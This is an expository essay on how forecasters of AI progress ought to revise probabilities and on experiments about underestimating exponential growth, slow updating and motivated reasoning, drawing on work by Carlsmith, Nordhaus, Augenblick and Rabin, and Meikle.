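The rule also limits how often a probability can grow by a large factor. Suppose a forecaster gives an event probability p and sees a chance q of later raising that to at least x times p. Those cases add at least q × x × p to the average of the later probabilities, and the other cases can't add less than zero. The average has to equal p, so q is at most 1/x.

This argument concerns a single later date, but a forecast might reach x times p and then fall back. To cover that case, we can follow the forecast and stop when it first reaches x times p, or when the outcome is known if it never gets there. Aldous (2013), in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, explains the relevant theorem in terms of gambling. A gambler who can't see the future gains nothing on average by choosing when to quit a series of fair bets. Sound revisions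 behave like fair bets, so the average forecast at the stopping point is still p, and the same algebra shows that the chance of *ever* reaching x times p is at most 1/x.

Someone whose forecast is 1% should therefore see at most a 50% chance of it ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of it ever reaching 10%. The limit also applies to pessimists. A person who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe gives survival a 0.01% chance, so they should see at most a 1% chance of their confidence in catastrophe ever dropping to 99%.

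A related limit applies more directly to people who revise at each release. A claim H and a result E together can't be more likely than H alone, so P(H | E) is at most P(H)/P(E). A result that a forecaster thought 80% likely can multiply the probability of any claim by at most 1.25, and a result they thought 50% likely can at most double it. A new model that performs about as well as a forecaster expected therefore can't by itself justify a large jump.

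Carlsmith applies this to an estimate by the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk of AI catastrophe at one in five million and later called even that too generous. Suppose someone with this estimate raised it to 1% after seeing GPT-6, which was not yet released when Carlsmith wrote. That is a 50,000-fold increase, so beforehand they should have given a model that impressive less than a 1 in 50,000 chance. If they had instead thought such a model more likely than not, seeing it could raise their estimate to no more than one in 2.5 million.

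The bound still leaves room for large rises that come to nothing. Aldous gives an example from elections: if every candidate starts with less than a 20% chance, then on average five of them will reach 20% at some point, though only one can win. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts*, work out how high a sound forecast should climb when the event never happens. If the forecast moves smoothly, one that starts at p reaches a higher level x with probability p/x. From there, the event still fails to happen with probability 1 − x. Multiplying the two and dividing by 1 − p, the overall chance that the event doesn't happen, gives

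P(forecast reached x, given that the event did not happen) = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − x) / x)

A forecast that starts at 30% will therefore reach 60% in about 29% of the cases where the event never happens, or at most that often if it moves in jumps. So a forecaster who went up to 60% after an impressive release may have reasoned well even if the prediction then failed. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner compared the formula with ESPN's live win probabilities. In 1,832 American football games, the losing teams' highest probabilities were about as high as they should have been. In 8,261 basketball games they were too high, and peaks that should have occurred in at most 10% of games occurred in 13%.

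### When steady upward revision is sound

Forecasters should usually expect new evidence to move them further towards what they already believe. Someone who thinks a candidate is 90% likely to win an election should also expect the candidate to do well in the next debate, and so expect to be more than 90% confident afterwards. Similarly, someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely should usually expect to find it even less likely as evidence comes in. Carlsmith therefore treats steadily growing worry in such a person as a warning sign. There are exceptions, and he credits the researcher Katja Grace with examples of them.

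In one example, a passenger in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign one mile ahead will read "No waterfall". One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill, so the passenger's chance of dying is 0.8 × 10% = 8%. If the boat reaches the one-mile point and there is no sign, that chance rises to 10%. If there is a sign, it falls to zero. The passenger is therefore right to be 80% confident of becoming more worried about dying, even though death is unlikely.

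A person could similarly think that advanced AI will probably arrive by 2070, that it will probably do no great harm, and that evidence about the harm will come late. Each sign that AI is on its way should then make them more worried, but only slightly, and only if they can't tell earlier how harmful it will be. In the waterfall example, a passenger who jumps to 50% when the sign fails to appear must have seen something else, or must have been wrong to start at 8%.

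Forecasts of capability can follow the same pattern. Suppose capability starts at 1 and every six months has an 80% chance of doubling and a 20% chance of stopping for good. After two years, or up to four doublings, the level is 1 with probability 0.2, 2 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, 4 with probability 0.128, 8 with probability 0.102, and 16 with probability 0.8⁴ = 0.41. The mean forecast, weighting each level by its probability, is about 8.4. The forecaster repeats the calculation every six months while progress continues.

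| When the forecast is made | Capability at that time | Mean forecast for the two-year mark | Next forecast if capability doubles (80%) | Next forecast if it stops (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 8.4 | 10.3 | 1 |
| After 6 months | 2 | 10.3 | 12.3 | 2 |
| After 12 months | 4 | 12.3 | 14.4 | 4 |
| After 18 months | 8 | 14.4 | 16 | 8 |

The rule holds in every row. In the last row, 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 8 = 14.4. If progress never stops, the forecasts rise from 8.4 to 10.3, 12.3, 14.4 and then 16. The forecaster expected each rise and allowed for it correctly, though an observer might think the forecaster had failed to learn the same lesson four times. In the 59% of cases where progress does stop, the same method produces one sharp fall of between 6 and 9 points.

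The run of small rises can be much longer. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. If he has even odds of winning with 100 days to go, the chance of a gaffe is about 0.7% a day. Half the time he makes none, and a rational observer raises her estimate of his chances a hundred times in a row.

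A single history of upward revisions therefore doesn't prove an error, though a large enough rise can be suspicious. A time horizon can't be negative, so the 1/x limit applies to a mean forecast of it. In the earlier example of a horizon that doubles every six months, the no-change forecaster went from 1 hour to 16 and the equal-steps forecaster from 3 hours to 16. If those had been mean forecasts, the two forecasters should have given such large rises a chance of at most 6% and 19%, respectively. The forecaster who allowed for stopping went from 8.4 hours to 16, which had a 41% chance. This check doesn't work for a quantity that could fall without limit. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of mean forecasts for such a quantity, however erratic, is very likely under some process, because a tiny chance of an enormous move the other way can balance the average.

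Those two forecasters gave medians, which need not satisfy the rule. In the stopping example, the median forecast is 8 today, and in six months it has an 80% chance of being 16 and a 20% chance of being 1. The average of those later medians is 13 rather than 8, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. Anyone who accuses forecasters of predictable revision therefore has to check what kind of forecast they gave.

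The length of the run also matters. If the chance of stopping is 20% at each doubling, four doublings in a row are unremarkable, but twenty in a row, over ten years, would happen only about one time in 87. A forecaster should gradually lower the 20% estimate over such a run.

### Testing many revisions together

Forecasts on many separate questions can reveal a fault that a single history can't. The tests all rest on one equation. Let p be the present forecast, p′ the next one, and f any number that someone could have worked out before the revision. If the forecasts are sound, then

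average of f × (p′ − p) = 0

because the expected revision is zero whatever f happens to be. If the average over many questions is clearly different from zero, f would have helped to predict the revisions, and the forecaster should have used it.

| Choice of f | Pattern that it can detect |
|---|---|
| 1 | Revisions that go up, or down, on average |
| The previous revision | Rises that tend to follow rises, and falls that follow falls |
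| The present probability | High probabilities that drift higher while low ones drift lower, or the reverse |
| Twice the present probability, minus 1 | Drift towards 50% or away from it |

The economist William Nordhaus developed the test that uses the previous revision. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available at the time. Under his weaker standard, which is easier to test, forecasters need only use the information in their own past forecasts. If they do, successive revisions should be uncorrelated. Suppose some news justifies raising a forecast by 10 points, but a cautious forecaster raises it by 4 points now, 3 next month and 3 the month after. The first revision then predicts the other two. Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and found a positive correlation in 50 of 51 tests.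 He used successive forecasts of the same event, which can give a more powerful test than forecasts of different events, as he explained in an earlier working paper with the same title, Nordhaus (1985).

Forecasters may prefer small revisions because a big one looks like an admission of error. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, found that forecasters were slow to absorb news, a pattern consistent with a dislike of large, rapid changes. Forecasts from the same institution can differ in this respect. Arai (2014), in *Evaluating the Efficiency of the FOMC’s New Economic Projections*, found that US Federal Reserve policymakers' inflation projections generally passed a test of this kind, but their unemployment projections often failed it because the revisions were strongly correlated.

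Applying Nordhaus's test to AI forecasts would require some care in choosing questions. In the stopping example, 80% of upward revisions lead to another upward revision, yet the correlation is zero because the remaining 20% lead to a fall about four times as large. A researcher who included only the abilities that kept improving would miss those falls and find a false correlation. Averaging forecasts across a group can also mislead. If news reaches some forecasters in January and others in March, the average rises twice, even though each person correctly revised only once. Fuhrer, in *Intrinsic Expectations Persistence*, avoided this problem by using individual answers to surveys of households and professional forecasters, and still found that people reacted too little to new information.

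A correlation test can also miss a steady upward drift. A forecaster who added 5 points to every forecast at every release would show no correlation between revisions, since they would all be equal. He and colleagues measure the slope of a line relating each revision to the probability before it, and found that language models' beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. This measure would miss the drift too, because a uniform rise of 5 points would leave the slope at zero. The simplest way to test the charge that forecasters of AI keep revising upward is to average their revisions over many questions and see whether the result is above zero.

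Augenblick and Rabin compare how much a probability moves with how much more certain the forecaster becomes. They measure movement by squaring each revision and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a single revision from p to p′, the algebra gives

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1) × (p − p′)

The forecaster knows the first factor before the revision, and the second averages zero, so on average movement equals the fall in uncertainty.

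Two coin tosses provide a check. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty the tosses remove.

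Too much movement suggests that a forecaster overreacts or forgets earlier evidence, and too little suggests that they underreact. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% on many questions and moves to the right answer each time in ten steps of 5 percentage points. Movement is 10 × 0.05² = 0.025 per question, a tenth of the 0.25 fall in uncertainty. This would be strong evidence of reacting too slowly if it happened on many independent questions, but no evidence on a single one, because forecasts about the politician who never makes a gaffe move in much the same way.

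The best-known evidence points the other way. Augenblick and Rabin examined more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20%. Random errors in the recorded forecasts also add movement, but they could account for the whole 20% only if they were large enough to spread reports of a true 50% over nearly half the scale. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) found a far larger excess in people's expectations of their own wages, with movement at 518% of the fall in uncertainty.

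These findings and Nordhaus's finding that forecasters revise slowly can both be right, though they seem to conflict. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*). If AI forecasters behave the same way, they would overreact to minor news and underreact to a major advance, which is a different error from ignoring everything between releases.

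Random errors in recorded forecasts have the opposite effect on Nordhaus's test, pushing the correlation between successive revisions below zero. If a recorded forecast is too high by chance, the revision before it looks too large and the one after it too small, as *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* explains for its own measurements. Errors of this kind therefore can't explain the positive correlations that Nordhaus found.

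Any of these tests can miss the habit of updating only after each release. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a person who misses evidence can still pass, because their beliefs would be sound in a world where that evidence never appeared. A forecaster who reads nothing between releases but responds sensibly to each one might pass for the same reason. f can expose the habit only if it includes the evidence the forecaster ignored. For example, f could be the gap between a published trend and the forecast at the time. If the forecasters furthest below the trend later made the largest upward revisions, on questions chosen in advance, the trend held information they could have used sooner.

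### When a future revision is a poor guide

The rule assumes the forecaster's later opinion will be a sound response to evidence, which may not be true. Carlsmith gives the example of a person with a phobia of flying who knows that once on board they will think a crash much more likely. They shouldn't raise their estimate today, because they learn nothing new about the plane's safety by boarding it. Similarly, someone who expects to be alarmed by the next AI system might reasonably treat the alarm as a passing mood.

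Carlsmith accepts that this is a matter of judgement, but he mostly trusts his future self, who will have seen more. He also applies the principle in both directions, so if he expects to find advanced AI less frightening when he encounters it, he should be less worried now. A release gives people new information, such as what the system can and can't do, and also makes things they already knew more vivid. Only the new information is a reason to revise a forecast, so a forecaster who expects to be shaken has to ask which of the two will cause that reaction.

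Very small probabilities raise another difficulty, because people often make them up on the spot. Carlsmith imagines someone who, when pressed for the probability that the next US president will be a potato, says one in 10⁵⁰ and a moment later changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. By the 1/x limit, they should have given themselves less than a one in a billion chance of ever raising their estimate that much. But they have learned nothing and made no real error about potatoes, since neither number was a considered belief. Similarly, a jump from one in five million to 1% may show only that the first figure was a way of saying "no". Carlsmith still thinks rough probabilities of AI catastrophe are worth debating. The difficulty is much smaller when someone moves from 5% to 40% after careful thought both times.

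Even carefully considered opinions may not change as the theory requires. Aldous notes that the mathematics describes someone who lists every relevant event, assigns a probability to every combination, and then rules out the combinations that don't happen. Nobody forecasts elections that way, let alone AI. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people may be able to keep only part of their evidence in mind at once, so their estimates swing from day to day as they focus on different considerations. Such swings violate the theory's requirement, but they don't show that the person has misjudged any particular piece of evidence.

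The rule also doesn't justify staying close to an old forecast. Carlsmith advises someone who once gave a risk of one in five million, and now finds 20% convincing, not to settle on a lower number just because the change looks impossibly large. He thinks it is more likely that the first number was wrong. Soon after publishing his own estimate of 5%, he more than doubled it, a change that should have been less than 50% likely by his earlier figures. He thinks the best response to such a mistake is to say "oops" and move straight to the better estimate.

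## Experiments on how people project growth

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how closely people resemble the equal-steps forecaster in the earlier example. They study exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how large a quantity growing at a constant rate will become. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the protocol for a review of this research, defines the bias, following the economists Stango and Zinman, as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them ...".

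### Continuing a series of numbers

In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a rising series, such as pollution figures, in a table or a graph and asked them to continue it by intuition. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summed up the answers in a formula. If each value in the series is e^b times the one before, people continued it as if the factor were

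α × e^(βb)

where α was 1 or slightly more and β was usually below 0.2. Suppose someone with α = 1 and β = 0.2 sees the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. This person treats a quantity that doubles every period as if it grew by about 15%, and expects it to reach 32 after five more periods. At the true rate it will reach 512.

Linear projection, which adds equal steps, would give 16 + 5 × 8 = 56, so the forecast of 32 is even lower than a linear one. Keren, following Wagenaar, assumed that people see that the growth is exponential but misjudge its rate, while Jones thought a polynomial, a curve built from powers of time such as its square, fitted the answers better. On both accounts people expect some acceleration, so exponential growth bias is a slightly different error from linear projection.

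Longer series did not improve the answers, but Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found a much smaller error when the numbers fell instead of rising. About a quarter of the people who saw falling numbers continued them correctly. Many kinds of growth can be presented as either rising or falling numbers. In the model of AI tasks as chains of steps, for example, doubling the horizon is roughly the same as halving the error rate.

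Stango and Zinman studied exponential growth bias in household finance. People with a stronger bias underestimated the interest on short-term loans and the benefits of long-term saving, and they borrowed more and saved less, according to the summary in *How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?* (Fansher, Adkins and colleagues, 2022). This is a correlation, and general difficulty with numbers might explain part of it.

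A saver with this bias behaves much like someone who updates only after each AI release. Suppose she has $1,000 at 10% annual interest and expects to gain $100 every year. She forecasts $3,000 in twenty years. A year later she has $1,100 and will earn $110 in the coming year, so the same method gives $3,190 for the same date. The year after that, it gives $3,388. The true figure is $6,727, which she could have calculated on the first day because she already knew the interest rate.

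Paying people for accurate answers doesn't remove the bias. The economists Levy and Tasoff contributed to this finding and to the finding that the people who think most consistently in linear terms are especially confident in their forecasts. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, also found strong overconfidence in an experiment that paid participants for performance. They distinguish arithmetic problems, which a pocket calculator would solve, from conceptual ones, such as not understanding what exponential growth is.

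### Forecasts of COVID-19

People can mistake exponential growth for linear growth even when they are looking back rather than forecasting. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, ran three online studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants estimated the total number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates formed almost a straight line, which was too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

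In the second study, Lammers and colleagues told half the participants that many people wrongly assume cases grow at a constant pace, and that US cases were doubling every three days. This made their guesses less linear. In the third, everyone read the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the total 15 days ahead. One group forecast only that total. The other first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart, and its final forecasts were 173% higher. Earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed, and Lammers and colleagues suggest that people learned more readily here because the threat was personal and constantly in the news.

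Fansher and colleagues gave people five weekly case totals in a table, a line graph or plain text and asked for forecasts three, six and nine days ahead. Tables led to more accurate forecasts than graphs, but people who saw graphs were more confident. In the first of the three experiments, 400 of the 1,198 people recruited gave forecasts that were impossible for a running total, most of them below 1,000 cases when the country already had around 100,000. Fansher and colleagues excluded these people, but in a study without such a check, a misunderstood question would look like severe exponential growth bias.

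Knowing about the bias does little to prevent it. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked participants how they thought other people would answer. Of the participants who had to estimate case numbers, between 83% and 91% correctly expected others to guess too low, and then guessed too low themselves. The error was smaller when the question gave a doubling time instead of a daily growth rate.

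The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski recommends counting doublings for the same reason. If cases rise from 500 to 1,000 in a week, then at that rate they will reach 8,000 in three more doublings, or three weeks, even though 8,000 seems far off. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, Kucharski also advises people to write down their predictions, because those who fail to imagine exponential growth tend to forget afterwards that they failed.

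### Linear and logarithmic charts

Exponential growth looks straight on a logarithmic scale, which should make it easier to extend by eye, but experiments have had conflicting results. Some found better forecasts with a logarithmic scale, while others found more mistakes, even among professional ecologists. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) suspected that the earlier studies disagreed because they set different tasks.

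In one experiment, 95 university students in Vilnius saw a chart of invented COVID-19 cases in Spain, the Czech Republic and Finland. Half saw it on a linear scale and half on a logarithmic one. The Czech outbreak followed the Spanish one with a delay, while the Finnish outbreak stayed small.

| Question | Correct, linear scale | Correct, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| How many cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
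| In which of two periods did Spanish cases rise more? | 95% | 42% |
| How did the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic change? | 93% | 54% |
| Will Czech cases grow like Spain's or like Finland's? | 60% | 96% |

The logarithmic scale made the chart harder to read but helped students predict what would happen next. About half of the students who used it thought Spanish cases had risen equally in both periods, because the two steps looked the same height. On the last question, the students with the linear chart did little better than the 50% they would have got by guessing.

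Students also estimated the number of Czech cases on day 10, guessing too low from the linear chart and too high from the logarithmic one. Computer science students did no better than language students at first, but they gained more from a short lesson on how to read the charts.

These results are relevant to AI because published charts of its progress often use logarithmic scales. Someone who extends METR's time-horizon line by eye on such a chart is unlikely to miss that the horizon is growing exponentially, but may well misread the values at the end of the line. A reader might also take the straight line to mean that AI improves by the same amount each year. According to Iowa State University's *BBC discusses Bhattacharya paper* (2020), the economist Joydeep Bhattacharya and his co-authors had a similar worry about COVID-19 and speculated that logarithmic charts in the media had been counterproductive.

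### When flattening a trend is sensible

People also tend to expect trends, whether up or down, to weaken. This habit, called trend damping, may have a sound basis. Fansher and colleagues trace it to experience, since much of the exponential growth people encounter is the early part of an S-shaped curve.

How much to damp a forecast depends on how near the limit is. Suppose the best score on a benchmark starts at 1% and follows an S-shaped curve, with the ratio of right answers to wrong ones doubling every period. The table compares the true score three periods ahead with two forecasts based only on the last two scores.

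| Score now | True score three periods later | Equal steps | Constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | 24.4% | 9.6% | 29.3% |
| 13.9% | 56.4% | 33.2% | 89.7% |
| 39.3% | 83.8% | 83.8% | 163% |
| 56.4% | 91.2% | 107.8% | 167% |

From a score of 3.9%, projecting a constant growth rate overshoots by about 5 points, so slight damping would help, while projecting equal steps falls about 15 points short. From 13.9%, the actual result is nearer the middle of the two projections, and splitting the difference would miss by only about 5 points. From 39.3%, equal steps are exactly right. From 56.4%, even equal steps overshoot, and only a forecaster who expects the steps to shrink can be right. The early scores look like plain exponential growth, so a forecaster can't tell from them how much damping to apply, but does at least know that a benchmark score can't exceed 100%.

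COVID-19 cases had no such label. The United States had recorded about 200,000 by the end of March 2020. Lammers and colleagues gave their participants a rate of doubling every three days. At that rate, the total would have reached 6.4 million 15 days later, but the country did not record its millionth case until late April. Participants who calculated perfectly would have greatly overestimated the number of cases, and some of those who appeared to show exponential growth bias may have expected lockdowns to slow the spread.

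The same doubt applies to the time horizon, which has no maximum. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data and finds that growth has already passed its steepest point, although METR's tasks are a poor guide to the longest horizons. Someone who forecasts less than the exponential trend implies because they accept this curve has a good reason and is not making an arithmetical mistake.

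### From the laboratory to AI forecasters

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case of people failing to understand exponential growth. Assuming that capabilities double every seven months, it calculates that AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. This figure measures the difficulty of tasks that AI can complete. A reader who finds it incredible might have exponential growth bias, but might instead accept the arithmetic and doubt that the doubling will last that long, or that a 5,000-fold increase on this measure means 5,000 times the capability.

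In most of the experiments, people either knew the growth rate or saw a series that followed one exactly, and the only difficulty was projecting it without calculating. AI forecasters can do the multiplication in a spreadsheet, but they have to decide which trend to extend and for how long.

Expertise alone doesn't eliminate the bias, however. Schonger and Sele (2021) found large errors in a highly educated sample that was aware of the bias. The evidence on mathematical training is mixed. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that it made no difference, while a more recent study of charts found smaller errors among people who knew more mathematics. An AI researcher who answers a survey in a few minutes may well rely on the same intuition as everyone else. The experiments are therefore better evidence about quick guesses, including those by experts, than about calculated forecasts. They also provide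 little evidence about conservatism, the tendency to revise too little when new evidence comes in, because most participants made a single forecast.

### What people thought AI could already do

Nathan Meikle, then a doctoral student at the University of Utah, tested the idea directly on AI. His *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018) reports six studies with Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In September 2017, he asked 213 of them when computers or robots would be able to do, or had already done, each of twelve tasks. By his account, computers had clearly done four of the tasks.

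| Task | Year computers did it | Median answer | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human in an image-matching contest | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional at poker | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |

More than half of the participants thought each task was still in the future. For four more tasks that computers had arguably done, such as translating as well as a person and writing news articles that readers couldn't tell from human ones, the median predictions ranged from 2025 to 2030. A majority thought computers would never write a blockbuster screenplay (52%) or found a religion (73%), two tasks that computers clearly had not done.

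Meikle attributes the late dates to exponential growth bias, but the simplest explanation is that people hadn't heard the news. Earlier that year, a program called Libratus had beaten four poker professionals over 20 days. Someone who missed the story and guessed the next round number was three years off without projecting anything. The cancer example is also weaker than the others, because the dissertation's main evidence is an IBM system that matched doctors' choices of treatment, which is a different task from identifying the type of cancer. The result still matters for forecasting, because people who assume that future AI will do what present AI does will forecast too low, and lower still if their picture of present AI is several years old.

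In the second study, laypeople put major advances earlier than experts did, the opposite of what Meikle expected. He gave 388 people questions from two earlier expert surveys. For AI able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, the laypeople's median date was 2040 for a 50% chance and 2055 for a 90% chance, compared with 2045 and 2075 for the experts. Their median date for a 50% chance of a computer passing an hour-long Turing test, in which it has to be taken for a person in a typed conversation, was 2030, ten years before the experts' median.

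The hypothesis failed, at least as a claim about the gap between laypeople and experts. The comparison isn't quite fair to the experts, who answered several years earlier and had seen less progress. Both groups could also be wrong in the same direction. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that laypeople always expect AI to progress slowly.

The same dissertation includes an informal comparison between an expert and laypeople. Meikle asked Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, when self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Russell, who called himself more pessimistic than most experts, thought it probably wouldn't happen until 2025 or 2030. The median answer from 100 laypeople was 2055, which Meikle took as a sign that they would be surprised. The first of Russell's dates has passed and human drivers still cover nearly all of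 those miles, so the laypeople may turn out to be closer. However, the outcome depends on how widely the cars are adopted as much as on what they can do.

Meikle's third study measured exponential growth bias with money. Each of 455 people imagined $1 in a bank at one of six interest rates, from 10% to 500% a year, and guessed the balance after 20 and 40 years without calculating. At 10%, the right answer after 20 years is $6.73. The median error was $3.73, the same error as adding ten cents a year and answering $3. At 50%, the right answer after 40 years is about $11 million. Every participant guessed too low, and the median error implies a typical answer of around $135. Adding fifty cents a year would have given $21, so these people allowed for some acceleration, but only about as much as a 13% interest rate would produce.

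A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by about 230% a year, close to the 250% rate at which 98.6% of people in the experiment guessed too low. But growth of 250% a year produces 36 doublings in twenty years, while a five-year forecast of the time horizon at METR's original pace includes fewer than nine, so the errors in the experiment are far larger than any that AI forecasters could make over five years.

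### Unwelcome conclusions

People may also reject a forecast because they dislike it. This is a form of motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusions one prefers. In Meikle's fourth study, 802 people chose how much more intelligent humans were than computers, or the reverse, and then how fast computers were improving. A program calculated what their answers implied 50 years ahead. Someone who thought humans were 1,000 times more intelligent and computers improved by 50% a year was told that computers would become about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Other participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees.

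On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement with the implied result was 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees. The gap was wider among the 318 people who had chosen growth of 50% a year or more, at 4.31 against 4.89. This fits motivated reasoning, but the effect is small, and all four averages are above the midpoint of the scale. People can also believe that computers now improve by 50% a year without believing that this will continue for 50 years. Such doubt is ordinary trend damping, so only the difference between humans and chimpanzees is evidence of wishful thinking.

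Meikle and Bonner later published two experiments on the same theme, with several hundred American participants, in *Unaware and Unaccepting*. They again found that people reject unpleasant implications even when they have predicted the growth rate themselves, according to the University of Kansas article *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* (2024). The article itself understates exponential growth, putting the value of a penny doubled 64 times at more than 184 billion dollars when the correct figure is 184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

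The dissertation's fifth study kept each forecast the same but varied the consequences attached to it. Meikle asked 639 people how far they agreed with four statements, one of them that by 2060 computers or robots would be able to do most of the tasks that people do today. Some versions gave only the forecast, some added a benefit such as freedom to pursue one's passions, and some added a harm such as mass unemployment. Average agreement was 4.16 for the neutral versions, 4.15 for the pleasant ones and 3.66 for the unpleasant ones. Part of the drop may reflect a view about economics, since a person can believe in capable robots and doubt that they will cause mass unemployment. However, adding a benefit also gave people another claim to accept, and agreement barely changed.

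In the last study, Meikle tested whether the two biases reinforce each other. He told 909 people that computers would either help humans with or replace them in 50,000 American jobs by 2018, and that the number would then rise each year by 50,000, 10% or 50%. They then rated the claim that computers would reach essentially all jobs by 4516, 2101 or 2055, respectively. People agreed more when the outcome was pleasant (4.09 against 3.48) and when growth was slowest rather than fastest (3.99 against 3.63).

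The second comparison confounds growth rate with date, since almost anything could happen by 4516. Meikle's date for the fastest growth, 2055, is also later than it needed to be. At 50% a year, 50,000 jobs become 125 million, his figure for all US jobs, by 2038, so people who doubted the claim for 2055 were rejecting a weaker claim than the stated rate implied. But the gap between slow and fast growth was not significantly larger for the unpleasant outcome, so the study gave no clear evidence that people project growth worse when they dislike where it leads.

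## Why people change their minds only when a new system appears

Underestimating growth explains why a forecast is too low, but not why a forecaster leaves it unchanged for months and then revises it in the week of a release. Psychology offers several explanations, including conservatism and anchoring, which both come from experiments unrelated to AI. There is less evidence on beliefs about AI itself, and most of it comes from opinion surveys, a few experiments, and changes in forecasts and bond prices around releases. Waiting for a release can also be sensible, and it may be hard to tell a forecaster who waits for good reasons from one who waits by mistake.

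### Urns and chips

In a typical experiment on conservatism, the tendency to revise beliefs too little, one urn holds 70 red chips and 30 blue ones, and another holds 30 red and 70 blue. The experimenter picks an urn by tossing a coin and draws 12 chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Participants then estimate how likely it is that the chips came from the mostly red urn.

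A red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red urn as from the other, and a blue chip is 3/7 times as likely. The four blue chips therefore cancel four of the red ones, and the remaining four red chips give odds of

(7/3)⁴ ≈ 29.6 to 1

or a probability of about 97%. People typically answer between 70% and 80%. An answer of 70% would be right after a single red chip.

*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) reports three experiments of this kind. Participants were about equally conservative regardless of the starting probabilities or the number of chips they saw. They were less conservative when each chip carried less information, and they learned more when they were paid for good answers. *Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 1968) estimates that people need two to five observations to change their opinion as much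 as one should. In the example above, that would put their answers between 66% and 84%.

Edwards thought people mostly understood each observation but failed when they had to combine several. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, proposed instead that people's answers understate their opinions because they avoid stating extreme odds. People may also discount what an experimenter tells them about the urns, which would make some caution reasonable.

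If AI forecasters are conservative in this way, they will raise their estimates too little after an impressive release, and the estimates will still be too low when the next one arrives. That would explain repeated revisions in the same direction, like those Nordhaus found in economic forecasts. It doesn't explain why forecasters revise only after releases, because a conservative forecaster makes some revision, though too small, after every piece of news, including test results and spending figures published between releases.

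### Minor and major releases

Most of the early experiments used fairly strong evidence. Augenblick and colleagues studied weak evidence as well. They told 500 people that a computer had randomly chosen a green or a purple deck of cards, and gave them the mix of diamonds and spades in each deck. They then showed them one card and asked how likely each deck was to be the chosen one. The mixes ranged from nearly identical, which made the card almost uninformative, to so different that the card almost identified the deck.

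Let p be the correct probability of the likelier deck, and measure the strength of the evidence by S = log(p / (1 − p)). On average, people answered as if the strength were

0.88 × S^0.76

The table applies this formula to four cases, each starting from even odds.

| Correct answer | Answer given by the formula |
|---|---|
| 52.5% | 53.8% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 95% | 88% |

People changed their estimates too much when the correct answer was below about 64% and too little when it was above. Participants who did worse on a short reasoning test made larger errors in both directions.

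If the same holds for AI, people will overreact to a small update to an existing model and underreact to a major advance. The formula also implies that the effect of evidence depends on how it arrives. Suppose a year's evidence should move a forecaster from 50% to 95%. If it arrives as a single release, the formula predicts that the forecaster will move only to 88%. If it arrives as thirty equal pieces of news and the forecaster reacts to each separately, the small overreactions add up and the forecaster reaches 99%. By this reasoning, someone who follows AI news daily would become overconfident, while someone who notices only the big releases would update too little. However, when Augenblick and colleagues showed people three cards at once, they gave too little weight to the number of cards, so a reader who catches up on thirty items in one sitting probably wouldn't reach 99%.

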